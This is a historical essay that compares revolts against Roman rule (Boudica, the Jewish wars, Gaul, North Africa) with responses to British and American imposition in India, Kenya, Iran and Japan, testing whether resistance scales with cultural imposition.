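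Dio's account of the revolt is mostly about money. He says that the philosopher Seneca, Nero's adviser, suddenly called in loans of forty million sesterces, while Decianus Catus, the province's chief financial official, reclaimed sums that Claudius had given to leading Britons. The historian Ronald Syme dismissed the loan story because he thought Dio disliked Seneca. Even without that story, Dio and Tacitus agree that Roman exactions were the main cause.

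The Temple of Claudius at Camulodunum is the best evidence in Britain for a revolt against imposed culture, but it is ambiguous. The historian Gil Gambash, quoted in *Native Insurgency in the Western Roman Empire*, compares the temple to a red cloth waved in front of people whom the Romans had already plundered. It was also expensive, and the expense may have sent some nobles to moneylenders. When Boudica's army took the town, the last defenders held out in the temple for two days, so the rebels had a military reason to storm it as well as a symbolic one.

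Excavators have found thick layers of burnt debris from Boudica's revolt at Colchester, London and Verulamium (St Albans). Verulamium was largely a town of Britons, so the rebels also attacked neighbours who had prospered under Rome. The debris cannot show whether they hated those neighbours' Roman habits or wanted their goods. Tacitus says the rebels avoided the forts and went where the plunder was richest.

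When Boudica's revolt began, the Roman governor was on Anglesey attacking a centre of the druids, the priests of the Britons and Gauls. Although this was clearly an attack on a native religion, Isaac observes that no ancient writer gives it as a cause of the revolt.

### Were Romans resented for their culture?

Isaac surveyed revolts in the first and second centuries AD and found that ancient writers connected nearly all of them with some form of taxation and with the behaviour of tax collectors. Conscription was the main complaint in Thrace in AD 26, when Rome decided to put Thracian soldiers under Roman officers and send them anywhere in the empire. The Batavians had the same complaint in AD 69. Leaders often had personal grievances, and rebels spoke of liberty. Outside Judaea, Isaac found no revolt in this period that ancient writers traced mainly to religion. A Thracian revolt in 11 BC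 did have a religious element, about which Dio says little.

Taken at face value, the survey suggests that provincials revolted over the taking of money, land and men much more readily than over culture. But Rome rarely banned a religion or forced people to speak Latin, so provincials had few occasions to revolt against cultural imposition. The survey also depends on what Roman senators thought worth recording. They understood extortion, which they prosecuted in their own courts, far better than what a grove or a burial rite meant to a Briton.

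Tacitus thought about culture as a means of control. In chapter 21 of his biography of his father-in-law Agricola, who became governor of Britain in the late 70s AD, he describes how Agricola encouraged Britons to build temples, forums and town houses, and had the sons of chiefs educated in the Roman manner. Men who had recently refused to learn Latin now wanted to speak it well. They took to the toga, then to porticoes, baths and elegant dinners. Tacitus writes that the inexperienced called this civilisation, when it was part of their servitude.

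An inscription from the forum at Verulamium names Agricola, which supports Tacitus's claim that he encouraged building in Britain. The town had been rebuilding since it burned in Boudica's revolt less than twenty years earlier. If Tacitus is right, Britons who had fought confiscation then adopted far more Roman culture with no comparable revolt, because Agricola offered it as a mark of status. Tacitus's remark that this culture was part of their servitude is harder to use as evidence. He often contrasted hardy barbarians with soft Romans, and nothing shows that any Britons who wore the toga felt enslaved by it.

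### Judaea's repeated revolts

Judaea is hard to reconcile with theories that confine revolt to the early years of Roman rule. Rome annexed it in AD 6, and Jews later fought three major wars against the empire.

Tacitus attributes the war of 66–73 in Judaea to misgovernment by the procurators who ran the province. Josephus, a Jewish commander who went over to the Romans, says that the procurator Florus took money from the Temple treasury in Jerusalem, and that priests then stopped the daily sacrifice for the emperor's welfare. Until then Rome had mostly respected Jewish law. The main exception was the emperor Caligula's order, in about AD 40, to put a statue of himself in the Temple, which almost caused a revolt and lapsed only when his guards murdered him. Jews in Judaea had complaints about money like those in other provinces, but taking money from the Temple treasury was also sacrilege.

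The revolt of 115–117 began among Jews in Cyrene (in modern Libya), Egypt and Cyprus, and its causes remain obscure. Dio names two leaders, Andreas and Artemion, about whom historians know almost nothing. Isaac compares them with the popular leaders who appeared in Judaea after King Herod's death in 4 BC, amid economic hardship and hopes for a messiah. Local grievances may have contributed, but they do not easily explain why Jews rebelled at about the same time in provinces with different governors. A shared identity across provinces would help to explain the timing.

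### What caused the last revolt?

Simon bar Kokhba led the revolt of 132–136, during Hadrian's reign. Dio says that Hadrian provoked it by founding a Roman colony, Aelia Capitolina, at Jerusalem, which had been in ruins since AD 70, and by building a temple to Jupiter there. In his account, the Jews found it intolerable that foreigners should settle in their city and practice foreign rites there. The Historia Augusta, a collection of imperial biographies from the late fourth century, instead says in a single sentence that the Jews went to war because Rome had forbidden them to mutilate their genitals. Most readers take this to mean circumcision.

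The evidence for a circumcision ban before the Bar Kochba revolt is thin. Posen Library's *Ban on Circumcision* says scholars generally agree that the Historia Augusta contains falsifications. The historian Katell Berthelot says that historians have rightly dismissed the ban as the cause of the revolt, in a passage of her 2021 book quoted on the blog Scriptural Mormonism (2023). Some had cited a ruling by Hadrian, preserved in a Roman law collection, as support for the ban, but it deals only with castration. Livius' *The History Augusta on Bar Kochba* prints the ruling, which threatens anyone convicted of making eunuchs with loss of property.

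Other scholars still accept that Hadrian banned circumcision. Posen Library's *Hadrian's Prohibition of Circumcision* lists the ban among the causes of the revolt and reproduces a rabbinic tradition in which a man is led to execution for circumcising his son. Hadrian's successor, Antoninus Pius, later allowed Jews to circumcise their own sons, which suggests that some restriction existed by then. But neither the tradition nor the permission shows that the ban came before the revolt, since Hadrian could have imposed it during the revolt or as a punishment afterwards.

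The colony raises the same problem of sequence. The Christian historian Eusebius, writing in the early fourth century, presents it as a result of the war. In Huma-Num's *Cassius Dio Roman History LXIX.12.1*, a commentary on Dio's text, Marie Roux reports a possible compromise, in which Hadrian announced the colony before the war and built it afterwards. She prefers Dio's order of events on the strength of three finds:

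- Coins of Aelia Capitolina turned up in a cave in the Judaean desert together with coins of Bar Kokhba's government.
- An inscription shows that a legion honoured Hadrian in Jerusalem in 129/130, probably during a visit at which he could have founded the colony.
- Excavations along one of Jerusalem's main streets show that workers were replanning part of the city before the revolt.

These finds make Dio's account likely without proving it. The coins show that the colony existed before the war ended, but not that it existed before the war began. The inscription does not mention a colony, and the new streets could belong to a garrison town. Still, the finds together fit a foundation in about 130 much better than one in 136.

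The order of events matters a great deal for the proportionality claim. If the colony came first, religious imposition provoked a major revolt, but if Hadrian founded it to punish rebels, resistance led to the imposition, as with the governor in the invented example who issued decrees wherever there were riots. Some of the pressure on Jews in 132 certainly resulted from their earlier revolts. Rome destroyed the Temple in AD 70, during the first war, then stationed a legion in the ruins of Jerusalem and made Jews pay their former Temple tax to Jupiter's temple in Rome. After the revolt of 115–117, Rome tightened control over Judaea and added a second legion.

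Dio's religious explanation of the Bar Kokhba revolt could also be a stereotype, since Roman writers often described Jews as superstitious and hostile to foreigners. In Huma-Num's *Cassius Dio Roman History LXIX.12-14*, Roux rejects this possibility, partly because Dio describes Jewish monotheism fairly neutrally elsewhere. The rebels' own coins and letters are better evidence. The coins show the front of the destroyed Temple, with slogans about the freedom of Jerusalem. In letters preserved in desert caves, Bar Kokhba asks for palm branches and citrons for Sukkot. Historians have no comparable evidence from Boudica or Arminius.

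### How many people died?

Dio writes that the Romans razed 50 outposts and 985 villages and killed 580,000 men in raids and battles, and that nobody could count those who died of hunger, disease and fire. His account survives only in a summary by the eleventh-century monk John Xiphilinus. The historian Menahem Mor thinks Dio inflated the figures to excuse heavy Roman losses. According to Posen Library's *Historical Summary of the Revolt*, the number of dead seems to exceed half of ancient Judaea's largest possible population.

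In *Cassius Dio's figures for the demographic consequences of the Bar Kokhba War*, Raviv and Ben David (2021) use archaeological surveys to defend Dio's figures. They estimated in three ways how many settlements the Jewish region of Judaea could have held. The region had about 800 Arab villages in the sixteenth century, when it was probably less densely settled than under Rome. Surveys, including unpublished ones, have located between 1,345 and 1,465 Roman-period sites. In the northern hills, about a sixth of the region, they estimated 170 to 220 settlements from the decades before the revolt, which multiplied by six gives 1,020 to 1,320. Of the 131 sites in those hills with datable pottery from this time, 93 were abandoned.

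The surveys make Dio's 985 villages believable, though the third method assumes that the rest of the region was as densely settled as the northern hills. The destruction was enormous, but the surveys cannot confirm his figure of 580,000 deaths. Raviv and Ben David estimate the region's population at 500,000 to 650,000, so that figure would be 89% to 116% of it. They add victims from Galilee and from across the Jordan, and count civilians as well as fighters, but Dio refers to men killed in raids and battles and leaves the other deaths uncounted.

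Archaeologists have also mapped where people prepared to fight. In Judaea proper they have recorded more than 460 underground hiding complexes at about 250 sites, most of them from this revolt. Galilee has 75, but only about 20 of those date from the revolt. Jewish villages in Galilee largely escaped destruction, and settlement in the east of the region peaked in the following century. Galilean Jews had the same religion and heard of the same insult to Jerusalem, but most did not join, so the insult alone was evidently not enough to cause a revolt. They lived further from the city, and a legion had its camp on Galilee's southern edge.

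### Why Gaul mostly stopped

Gaul revolted on a large scale under Vercingetorix, and parts of it revolted again in AD 21 and AD 69–70. After that, Gauls fought in Roman civil wars and later produced emperors of their own, but they made no serious attempt to restore an independent Gaul. Tacitus's account of a meeting at Reims in AD 70 suggests why. Gallic delegates debated joining the revolt and chose peace. They could not agree on which people would lead the war or where a free Gaul would have its capital.

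Gallic nobles also had much to lose. Many were Roman citizens, and in AD 48 Claudius opened the Senate to leading Gauls, starting with the Aedui. During the civil wars after Nero's death, a man of humble birth named Mariccus claimed to be a god and the liberator of Gaul. He gathered some 8,000 followers, but the Aedui put down his revolt. The historian Martin Goodman has argued that in Judaea, Rome relied on wealthy families who had little standing among other Jews and could not control them in the same way.

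Religion made compromise easier in Gaul. A Gaul could worship Lenus Mars, a local god with a Roman name, and also sacrifice to the emperor, whereas a Jew could pray for the emperor but could not worship him. Scripture, pilgrimage and the Temple gave Jews in distant towns a common identity, and they could remember foreign rulers failing to impose their gods on Jerusalem. In Huma-Num's commentary, Roux cites the archaeologists Boaz Zissu and Hanan Eshel, who think the rebels of 132 expected God to help them as he had helped the Maccabees. Tiberius and Claudius did suppress the druids, and druids were prophesying the end of Roman power in AD 70, but no single institution mattered to all Gauls as the Temple did to Jews.

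Another explanation is that Caesar had broken Gaul. The Greek biographer Plutarch claimed that Caesar killed a million people and captured a million more. These figures are surely too high, but the catastrophe was real. Such devastation explains little by itself, because Judaea revolted again two generations after its own catastrophe in 70. After the even greater destruction of 136, however, no Jewish revolt against Rome reached the same scale. On the inverted U, one could say that repression had finally passed the level at which it silences people, but nobody has independently measured that level.

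### A mostly quiet empire

Judaea was unusual among Roman provinces. In *Writing revolt in the early Roman empire*, Lavan observes that the large provincial revolts of the first two centuries AD mostly took place at the edges of the empire and soon after conquest. The empire's thousands of cities have left only scattered evidence of urban revolt, and peasant revolts have left almost no trace. Lavan sets out two explanations for this apparent rarity. Rome may have won consent by settling disputes predictably and restraining local magnates, or the poor may have kept quiet because Roman power backed the rich.

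Gambash takes the more generous view of Rome in *Rome and Provincial Resistance* (2015). He argues that Rome generally preferred negotiation, gave provincials ways to complain about their governors, limited its punishments after revolts and returned to normal government as quickly as it could. It celebrated victories over foreign enemies but seldom those over rebels. He treats Judaea as an exception because the rebels of 66 drove out a Roman army and Rome then dealt with them as a foreign enemy.

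Reviewers accepted much of this but questioned Gambash's choice of cases. The review of *Rome and Provincial Resistance* in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* cites Dalmatia, where Rome kept two legionary camps far from any frontier well into the first century and put officers in charge of local peoples for generations. David Breeze, writing for Classics for All, notes that Agricola set out to exterminate the Ordovices of north Wales and that the emperor Septimius Severus ordered similar treatment for the Caledonians. These cases make the violence in Judaea look less exceptional. If Gambash is right, many provinces were quiet because Rome demanded little and listened to complaints, which would be compatible with the proportionality claim.

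Historians also have to allow for how Romans wrote about revolt. Kreiner credits Lavan and Greg Woolf with showing that ancient authors shaped these stories to fit literary conventions, earlier narratives and their own agendas. Dio gives Boudica a long speech mentioning the queens Nitocris of Egypt and Semiramis of Assyria, whom she is unlikely to have heard of. Caesar chose the words in which the Gaul Critognatus warns of perpetual slavery. According to Isaac, Roman writers usually blamed local officials, never the emperor, and described revolts as beginning and ending with their leaders.

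This also weakens Dyson's model. He thought charismatic leaders were important partly because the ancient accounts feature them so often, and he found similar leaders in colonial wars in North America. But an author who needs a villain and a worthy opponent will describe a greedy official and a noble rebel whatever happened. The dates of revolts are less open to this objection than the descriptions of the people involved.

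### Resistance without revolt in Roman Africa

In *La résistance africaine à la romanisation* (1976), the historian Marcel Bénabou argued that resistance quieter than revolt left traces in the names, languages and gods of North Africa. The best-known armed revolt there, led by the army deserter Tacfarinas, lasted from AD 17 to 24 and never seriously threatened Roman rule. Bénabou paid as much attention to culture as to armed revolt. Africans went on using Libyan and Punic names and languages and worshipping local gods. Many still honoured Baal Hammon, the old god of Carthage, under the Latin name Saturn. Bénabou saw this as a lasting resistance through which Africans adopted parts of Roman culture on their own terms.

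Yvon Thébert replied to Bénabou in the French journal *Annales* in 1978, asking in his title whether this was decolonised history or merely inverted history. French colonial historians had praised Rome for civilising Africans, and in Thébert's view Bénabou had kept their picture of two opposed blocs but switched sides. Thébert thought the important divisions ran through African society. Local notables adopted Roman ways because doing so strengthened their own position, so a poor farmer who kept his Punic name might have been excluded from Roman culture rather than opposed to it.

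Thébert's objection is strong because continuity is weak evidence of resistance. People keep their grandparents' names out of habit. To show backlash rather than survival, a historian would need evidence that attachment to local culture grew in response to Roman pressure. The cult of Saturn flourished in the second and early third centuries, when Roman Africa was most prosperous, but its worshippers put up their dedications in Latin. That looks more like selective adoption than a revival against Rome.

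The provincials whose opinions would settle the question left almost no record of what they thought. Few Libyan inscriptions survive, and those that scholars can read reveal little. Historians can use texts and excavations to date revolts, sometimes to the year, and Roman writers recorded the motives they assigned to rebels. The rebels' own reasons rarely survive, except in the coins and letters of Bar Kokhba's followers. Even less evidence survives about the far larger number of provincials who never rebelled.

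## Four case histories from British and American rule

Unlike most of Rome's provincials, people under British and American rule left petitions, court files, protest songs and interviews, so historians can often learn what rebels wanted, and sometimes what their more cautious neighbours thought of them. The pressure on people in India, Kenya, Iran and Japan ranged from a church refusing communion to an occupying army writing a new constitution.

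### India: a revolt, a retreat and a revival

The East India Company long kept missionaries out of its territories because it feared trouble, but in 1813 Parliament made it admit them under licence. In 1829 the governor-general, William Bentinck, banned sati (the burning of a widow on her husband's funeral pyre) in Bengal. Madras and Bombay followed within a year. The pace of change quickened in the 1850s. An 1850 act let converts to Christianity keep their right to inherit family property, and an 1856 act allowed Hindu widows to remarry. The Company also annexed several princely states, most provocatively Awadh, home to many of its own soldiers, in 1856.

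The ban on sati was the most direct attack on a religious rite, and it provoked no revolt. Officials had counted about 8,000 deaths by sati in the Bengal Presidency between 1815 and 1828, more than half of them around Calcutta. Orthodox Hindus in the city formed an association and sent a lawyer to London to appeal to the Privy Council, which rejected the appeal in 1832. They also faced opposition from other Hindus, including the Bengali reformer Rammohan Roy, who had campaigned against sati for years. Most families had never practised the rite, so the ban changed little for them.

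Far more people believed that the cartridge that set off the rebellion of 1857 affected them. Soldiers thought the army had greased it with the fat of cows and pigs. According to BFW Publishers' *Colonial Encounters in Asia, Africa, and Oceania, 1750–1950*, a school textbook, both Hindus and Muslims took this for a plot to defile them and convert them to Christianity. When officers let the men use their own grease, some saw the concession as proof that the rumour was true. A mutiny in the Bengal Army in May became a war across much of northern India. As underlying causes, the textbook lists the grievances of rulers who had lost power, landlords who had lost estates, overtaxed peasants, weavers put out of work by imported cloth, and religious leaders angry at missionary preaching.

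Historians disagree about how much religion mattered. William Dalrymple, in *The Last Mughal* (2006), points out that rebels in Delhi killed Indian converts to Christianity but spared Britons who had converted to Islam. Eric Stokes, in *The Peasant Armed* (1986), found that villagers elsewhere chose sides mostly because of local quarrels over land and taxes. Both can be right, since they studied different places.

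The revolt began in the north, although religious interference had been greater elsewhere. Missionaries had made far more converts in the south, around Madras, than in Awadh, and the ban on sati had affected Calcutta most, yet both areas stayed mostly quiet. The north had the Bengal Army, a large body of armed men from neighbouring districts who shared castes, relatives and complaints about their terms of service. They rebelled against a conversion that nobody had ordered, but they had the organisation that angry people in Calcutta lacked.

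The British reconquered the north with mass executions, then made concessions on religion. The Crown took over from the Company, and on 1 November 1858 officials read out Queen Victoria's proclamation across India. Milestone Documents' *Queen Victoria Proclamation about India* explains that she disclaimed "alike the Right and the Desire to impose our Convictions" on her subjects. She promised to respect their ancestral lands and customs and to open government posts to qualified people of any religion. She blamed the revolt on ambitious men who had deceived their countrymen. People who had not rebelled welcomed the proclamation in loyal addresses printed in The Gazette, the British government's official newspaper, and wrote in one that it "far exceeds our utmost expectations".

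The British retreated only in part. BFW Publishers observes that fear of another revolt made officials more cautious about trying to change Indian society. Most of Awadh's great landlords also got their estates back. But the government kept the widows' act and the ban on sati, and missionaries went on preaching.

### Why Indian movements grew after 1858

Religious interference shrank after 1858, yet religious and national movements multiplied. Muslim scholars opened a seminary at Deoband, north of Delhi, in 1866. In 1875 the Hindu reformer Dayananda Saraswati founded the Arya Samaj, a society that called for a return to the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures. Indian lawyers, journalists and other professionals formed the Indian National Congress in 1885. In 1905 the Swadeshi ("of one's own country") movement began a boycott of British goods. If one counts only religious imposition, this pattern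 is the opposite of what the proportionality claim implies.

One possible explanation is delay. The founders of Deoband had seen the British destroy what remained of Muslim rule in Delhi, and opened their school only eight years after the fighting. But Barbara Metcalf's *Islamic Revival in British India* (1982) shows that they taught Muslims how to live correctly without a Muslim ruler rather than organising against the British. They adopted classrooms, a fixed curriculum and examinations from British schools. Delay also does little to explain a boycott that began half a century after the revolt.

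Competition between religions explains the Arya Samaj better. The state had promised neutrality, and missionaries, Muslims and several kinds of Hindu competed for followers under its protection. Kenneth Jones's *Arya Dharm* (1976) traces the society's growth in Punjab, where its members debated missionaries, attacked orthodox Hindu priests and devised a ceremony to bring converts back. From the 1870s the census reported the size of each community, which gave each a reason to worry about decline. The missionaries' rivals were responding more to persuasion than to force.

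Congress grew out of the schools and law courts that Anderson's theory would lead one to examine. The universities of Calcutta, Bombay and Madras opened in 1857, the year of the revolt, and their graduates found the best government posts almost closed to them. Candidates for the senior civil service had to sit the examination in London. Congress asked for one in India too, and its speakers quoted the proclamation's promise back at the government. The retreat of 1858 had given educated Indians a standard by which to judge their rulers. It also left them more room to organise. The government permitted newspapers and public meetings, so they could oppose it without taking up arms.

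The Swadeshi movement began in response to the partition of Bengal, which the viceroy, Lord Curzon, carried out in October 1905. Many Bengali Hindus saw the partition as an attempt to weaken them. They burned foreign cloth, founded "national" schools and opened shops for Indian goods. In *The Swadeshi Movement in Bengal* (1973), Sumit Sarkar is cautious about the boycott's economic effect and shows how the movement's Hindu imagery put off Muslims, many of whom expected to gain from the new eastern province. The government deported or jailed several leaders, and in 1911 announced that it would reunite Bengal. The movement was strong resistance to British rule, but it is weak evidence of backlash against British values because Curzon had not banned a rite or imposed a belief.

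English education together with exclusion from power seems to best explain Congress and the leadership of Swadeshi. Competition explains more of the Arya Samaj, and the shock of defeat explains more of Deoband. British intrusion as a whole kept growing through courts, railways and taxes, even while religious interference shrank. A defender of the proportionality claim could cite this growth, but that would mean changing what counts as imposition after the fact. A better test came in 1891, when the government again intervened in family life by raising the age of consent for girls from ten to twelve. The nationalist Bal Gangadhar Tilak led loud protests, but they did not turn into a revolt.

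### Kenya: the missions and the pledge

In central Kenya, Protestant missions tried to end female circumcision, the cutting of girls' external genitals, among the Kikuyu, the region's largest people. The operation was part of an initiation that made a girl an adult, allowed her to marry and placed her in an age group for life. According to Pedersen's *National Bodies, Unspeakable Acts* (1991), the governors of Britain's East African territories agreed in 1926 to encourage a less severe form of cutting. African councils passed the necessary rules without protest, but hardly anyone obeyed them.

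Missionaries could punish people more effectively than the government because they controlled communion and much of the schooling. People had ignored a rule on the practice for three years when, in March 1929, a conference of the Protestant missions endorsed suspending church members who would not give it up. Converts had to sign a pledge that people called the *kirore*. Kareithi, writing in the Kenyan newspaper *The Standard*, traces the word to the thumbprints of those who could not write.

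The Kikuyu Central Association, a political party formed in 1924, had until then campaigned mainly for the return of land that the government had given to white settlers. When it began defending circumcision, it found a much larger audience. A protest song, the Muthirigu, spread across the Kikuyu districts in late 1929. Pedersen recounts that singers accused both the church and the government of corrupting girls and stealing land. In one version that Kareithi describes, a district commissioner had accepted uncircumcised girls as a bribe, so that white men would marry them and the Kikuyu would die out.

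The Church of Scotland's mission at Thogoto, near Nairobi, lost nine-tenths of its communicants. Pedersen says this happened within a single month, after the mission's leader, John Arthur, ordered his teachers to renounce both circumcision and the party. *Christian Literacy & Ethnic Debate in Northern Central Kenya*, Peterson's doctoral thesis, reports that the mission had already fallen from 2,500 communicants to 250 by August 1929. If Peterson's earlier date is correct, Arthur's order to the teachers came too late to have caused the exodus, and the pledge itself drove people out.

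Governor Edward Grigg responded by distancing the government from the missions. He made Arthur resign from the governor's Executive Council, where Arthur represented African interests. The administration banned performances of the Muthirigu but refused to impose a colony-wide ban on circumcision.

### The same pledge with different results

Tumutumu, a second Church of Scotland station further north, had demanded the same pledge a year earlier. Attendance at its schools rose from 2,855 in 1928 to 4,434 in 1929, while Thogoto's emptied. Some of the increase was a recovery from 1926 and 1927, when a quarrel over school gardens had closed many of Tumutumu's schools. But the schools could hardly have filled so quickly if most parents had found the pledge intolerable.

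Peterson attributes the difference to local politics. In the Mathira division, where Tumutumu gained most, prosperous landowning converts led the church. They argued that abandoning circumcision would make childbirth safer and earn the government's trust, and they used the pledge against the party's supporters, many of whom had weaker claims to land. A women's organisation, the Shield of Young Girls, protected girls who wished to avoid the operation. In 1931 its members told the local council they were astonished that men had so much to say about the operation, since men did not give birth.

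At Mahiga, a village school under the same station, the pledge led most of the congregation to leave the church. Missionaries had been building a stone house with an iron roof on land that a local clan considered its own, and young men had pulled up the government surveyor's pegs. When the pastor read out the new rule in 1928, people began to murmur. He asked for order using the English word "please", and one man thought he was calling the police. Those who left walked out together in 1930 and started their own school nearby. Only one of the older men stayed with the mission.

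The same church demanded the same pledge in these three places, so the size of the demand cannot explain what happened. The demand meant something different in each place. Landowners in Mathira saw it as a route to schooling and influence. People at Mahiga saw it as one more step towards losing their land and their daughters, a reasonable fear after decades of settlement by white farmers.

Peterson argues that older quarrels within families and clans drove events, whereas the usual account has party activists mobilising a united people to defend its culture. The contrast between Mathira and Mahiga supports him. The party still mattered, because it linked complaints about circumcision to complaints about land that people shared across districts. By the late 1930s independent Kikuyu associations were running dozens of schools. The associations remained Christian and were keen to teach English,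 so the families who left the missions had rejected their authority over initiation but kept much of their teaching. The government tolerated these schools until the 1950s, when it closed most of them during the Mau Mau rebellion.

### Meru, 1956: a ban that girls defied

The government came closest to a full ban on female circumcision in Meru, on the north-eastern slopes of Mount Kenya. Thomas (1996), in *Ngaitana (I will circumcise myself)*, reconstructed the episode from court records and interviews. In March 1956, while British forces were still fighting the Mau Mau, District Commissioner J. A. Cumber suggested to the district council that a ban would show its loyalty. In April the Njuri Ncheke, an officially recognised council of male elders, voted unanimously for one. One former headman recalled that nobody could argue with the authorities at such a time.

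Girls began defying the ban within hours. In one village they bought razor blades and went into the bush to cut each other while their parents listened to the headman's announcement. A former chief remembered coming home from the elders' meeting to find that all the girls had already done it. Over the next three years the authorities charged more than 2,400 people in the African courts, and thousands more appear to have paid fines to headmen and local councils. Fathers made up about 43% of those charged, the girls themselves 33%, mothers 20% and circumcisers 3%. Court fines ranged from 50 to 400 shillings, when a relatively well-paid shepherd earned 50 a month. In some places, government militiamen burned the girls' homes.

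The prosecutions alone do not prove backlash, because nearly every girl in Meru expected to undergo the operation before 1956, and many of the 2,400 cases therefore record people carrying on as before. Changes in the practice are better evidence. Girls acted at once and in groups, and later groups included children of eight or younger. The former headman who recalled that nobody could argue with the authorities also told Thomas that far fewer girls would have undergone the operation without the ban, because Christianity was spreading quickly. He was speaking almost forty years later, but other people she interviewed agreed that the ban had encouraged the practice.

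Thomas warns against reading the episode as a simple revolt against colonial rule. Few of the women could remember the official reasons for the ban, and nearly all denied that they had acted in support of Mau Mau. Girls feared that their community would still see them as children, and girls who had been cut mocked and beat those who had not. Grandmothers also urged girls to be cut. Women had always controlled initiation, and the male elders who voted unanimously for the ban had no authority over it, so their vote did not secure obedience.

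The government retreated in late 1957, after a white settler complained and the Labour politician Barbara Castle raised the ban in Parliament. The governor assured London that the elders had acted without influence from his officials, although Cumber had proposed the ban. Chiefs stopped bringing prosecutions, and the cases ended by March 1959. By then there were probably few uncut adolescent girls left to prosecute, so the end of the cases did not mean that people were complying with the ban.

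Girls had reduced a rite that once took years, with feasts and teaching, to a hurried cut in the bush, and in the longer run this persuaded some families that it was no longer worth keeping. Many women of that generation whom Thomas interviewed had decided against it for their own daughters, though most of them came from accessible areas with more schooling. Kenya's parliament banned the practice in 2011. A doctor asked the High Court to strike down the law as an "imperialist imposition", but the judges refused (AfricanLII, 2021).

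### Iran: America, the Shah and the revolution

The United States never governed Iran but worked through the Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, so Iranians could oppose American influence, their own ruler, or both. In August 1953 American and British intelligence services helped to overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, who had nationalised Iran's British-owned oil industry. Historians still disagree about how much the Shah's Iranian allies contributed to the coup, but most Iranians came to see it as the work of foreign powers.

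In 1963, with American encouragement, the Shah launched the White Revolution, which included land reform, votes for women and a literacy corps. Clerics objected to several of these measures and to his growing personal power. When police arrested the cleric Ruhollah Khomeini that June, crowds protested in several cities and troops shot many of the protesters. In October 1964 parliament gave American military personnel and their families immunity from Iranian courts. Khomeini told his followers that an Iranian who ran over an American's dog would face prosecution, but an American cook who ran over the Shah would not. The government exiled him within days.

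The revolution came fourteen years later. Small guerrilla groups killed several American officers and contractors in the 1970s, but there was no mass movement, even as the number of Americans in Iran grew to roughly 50,000. Protests spread from January 1978, after a newspaper insulted Khomeini. By December, strikes had stopped the oil industry and millions of people were marching. The Shah alternated between concessions and martial law, the kind of inconsistency Lichbach expected would encourage opponents. He left in January 1979, and his last government fell in February.

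Charles Kurzman's *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran* (2004) tests the usual explanations against interviews and documents from the time. Iran's economic trouble was no worse than that of other countries that had no revolution, and the people it hurt most did not lead the protests. Khomeini's supporters had to win over or push aside more cautious clerics before they could use the mosques as a revolutionary network. Kurzman concludes that many Iranians joined the protests when they came to believe that many others would, and that people who disliked the Shah had good reason to stay at home before then.

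His argument also applies to resentment of America. By 1978 the coup was 25 years old and the immunity law 14, so neither can explain why millions marched that year and not in 1970. The marchers' central demand was that the Shah go. The best-known attack on the United States, the seizure of its embassy in November 1979, came nine months after the monarchy fell and just after Washington admitted the Shah for medical treatment.

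Still, the two grievances overlapped. Khomeini complained in 1964 that the Shah had sold Iran's independence, and "independence" was one of the chief slogans of 1978. American support may also have contributed to the revolution apart from any resentment it caused. Mark Gasiorowski, in *U.S. Foreign Policy and the Shah* (1991), argues that it strengthened the Shah's state so much that he could ignore social groups a weaker ruler would have had to satisfy. The protesters were not united against American values, however. Liberal lawyers and writers had opened the campaign in 1977 by asking for constitutional government and human rights. The revolution is therefore strong evidence of opposition to a dependent autocrat, but weaker evidence of backlash against the values the United States promoted.

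### Japan: deep imposition with little violence

American officials changed Japan much faster than the British changed most of their colonies. In December 1945, under General Douglas MacArthur, they issued the Shinto Directive, which ended state support for the religion of the imperial cult. In February 1946 they took about a week to draft a constitution that reduced the emperor to a symbol, renounced war and gave women equal rights. They also barred some 200,000 people from public life and oversaw a land reform that cut the share of farmland worked by tenants from nearly half to about a tenth.

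Hardly anyone in Japan fought the American occupation. In *America's Role in Nation-Building* (2003), James Dobbins and colleagues counted no American combat deaths there after the surrender. Japanese people did protest about other things. Huge crowds demanded food in Tokyo in May 1946, and unions planned a general strike for February 1947, which MacArthur banned. Public opinion is harder to judge, because censors suppressed criticism of occupation policies and even references to censorship.

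John Dower's *Embracing Defeat* (1999) attributes much of the calm to the war itself. Close to three million Japanese had died, bombing had burned dozens of cities, and people were exhausted and furious with the leaders who had brought on the war. Many took up the reforms with enthusiasm. But defeat alone does not guarantee acceptance. After the American Civil War, white Southerners, though their region was beaten and ruined, used terror to overturn much of what the victors had imposed.

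MacArthur also ruled through people whom the Japanese already obeyed. Emperor Hirohito had announced the surrender himself, and the occupation kept him on the throne and left the civil service largely in place. In January 1946 MacArthur warned Washington that putting the emperor on trial might require a million troops. MacArthur was arguing against a trial, so the figure is not a reliable estimate, but the warning shows an occupier giving up one demand to protect the others. Dower stresses that by shielding the emperor from responsibility, the Americans made it harder for Japanese people to confront their own.

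In *Occupational Hazards* (2004), David Edelstein emphasises the Soviet threat, arguing that people tolerate an occupier more readily when both face a common enemy. Fear of communism helps explain why conservative politicians in Tokyo accepted American bases in 1951. It explains less about why Japan was quiet in late 1945, when the Cold War had barely begun and the occupation was releasing Communists from prison. Defeat and the emperor's cooperation came first, and the Soviet threat then gave Japanese leaders a reason to stay close to Washington.

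The target of the reforms probably mattered too. The Shinto Directive stopped the state from funding and enforcing a cult, but people could still worship at their local shrine. Tenants gained land, workers gained unions and women gained the vote. Those who lost most, such as officers and large landowners, had little public sympathy.

Large protests against American policy broke out in Japan in 1960, eight years after the occupation ended. Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi forced a revised security treaty with the United States through parliament after police removed opposition members. Hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated, a student died, and President Eisenhower cancelled a visit. The treaty survived, but Kishi resigned. Many protesters were defending the constitution Americans had written, which renounced war, against a military alliance the United States now wanted.

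### Which differences mattered?

Splitting the four cases into smaller episodes makes them easier to compare.

| Episode | Pace | Local backing | What people stood to lose or gain | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sati ban, Bengal, 1829 | Sudden, after long debate | Hindu reformers | A rite that few families practised | Petitions and a legal appeal |
| Northern India, 1850s | Fast | Weak among soldiers and landlords | Religion, status, land | War |
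| Thogoto, 1929 | Fast | Some older converts | Girls' adulthood; fear for land | Nine-tenths of communicants left |
| Mathira, 1928–29 | Fast | Prosperous landowners | Schooling and influence | Little; schools grew |
| Meru, 1956 | Immediate | Male elders, but few women | Girls' adulthood | Mass defiance |
| Iran, 1963–79 | Fast reforms, then a long delay | The Shah and his officials | Independence and political rights; land for some | Revolution |
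| Japan, 1945–52 | Very fast | Emperor, officials, unions | Land, votes and union rights for many | No armed resistance |

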